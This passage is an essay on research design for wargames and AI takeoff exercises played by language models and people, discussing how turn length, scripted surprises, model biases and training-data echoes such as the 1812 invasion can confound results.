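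Changing the phrase that sets the turn length can also change how many surprises occur. Snow Globe's developers instruct the model that writes the story to include unexpected consequences, so a year played in monthly turns would bring at least twelve rounds of surprises, while a year played in one turn might bring only one. If the monthly games ended in war more often, the reason could be the extra surprises rather than the shorter turns. To separate the two, the researcher would have to set the number of surprises per year.

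The more recent *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) used a tighter design, giving nine models the same history of a conflict and comparing their choices in the tenth round. Only the language of the instructions differed, so earlier choices could not explain the results. Researchers could likewise give models the briefing about a company's superhuman coder and change only the stated length of the next turn, and organisers could do the same with groups of people. This would show how turn length affects a single decision, and full games could show whether the effect grows over time.

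League and Dawson's own games show how easily an overlooked detail can decide the result. Their model players avoided war in a border dispute, even when one side was given new nuclear weapons. When that side was instead told to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. These were only a few games, and League and Dawson don't claim to know the cause. They propose running a few hundred games with one scenario and one fixed version of one model, varying the players' goals and the form of their moves. It would be natural to vary turn length as well.

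Running more games doesn't correct a model's biases. If a model is too willing to attack, a thousand games will measure that tendency precisely but show little about how people would act. Models may also repeat events from their training data. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model playing a takeoff exercise might similarly follow the plot of *AI 2027*, which is probably in its training data, and have China steal the American model in February however well the company guards it.

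Model players are also poor subjects for studying haste. They can respond to a deadline in the story, as GPT-5.2 did, but a facilitator counting down from ten doesn't make them panic. A researcher can give a model less room to reason by limiting how much it writes before it answers. That may lead to worse decisions, but there is no reason to expect the same mistakes a flustered person makes. In the three-version experiment, models would therefore be most useful for comparing A with B, and people would have to play B and C.

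Models could also help with the question about slow governments. A researcher could have them play 200 games with two government actions per turn, 200 with four and 200 with eight, with everything else unchanged. If the governments started preventing problems once they had eight actions, the limit of two could explain much of what the facilitators saw. The researcher could then run a few dozen games with people, using two actions and eight, to check whether human players change in the same way.
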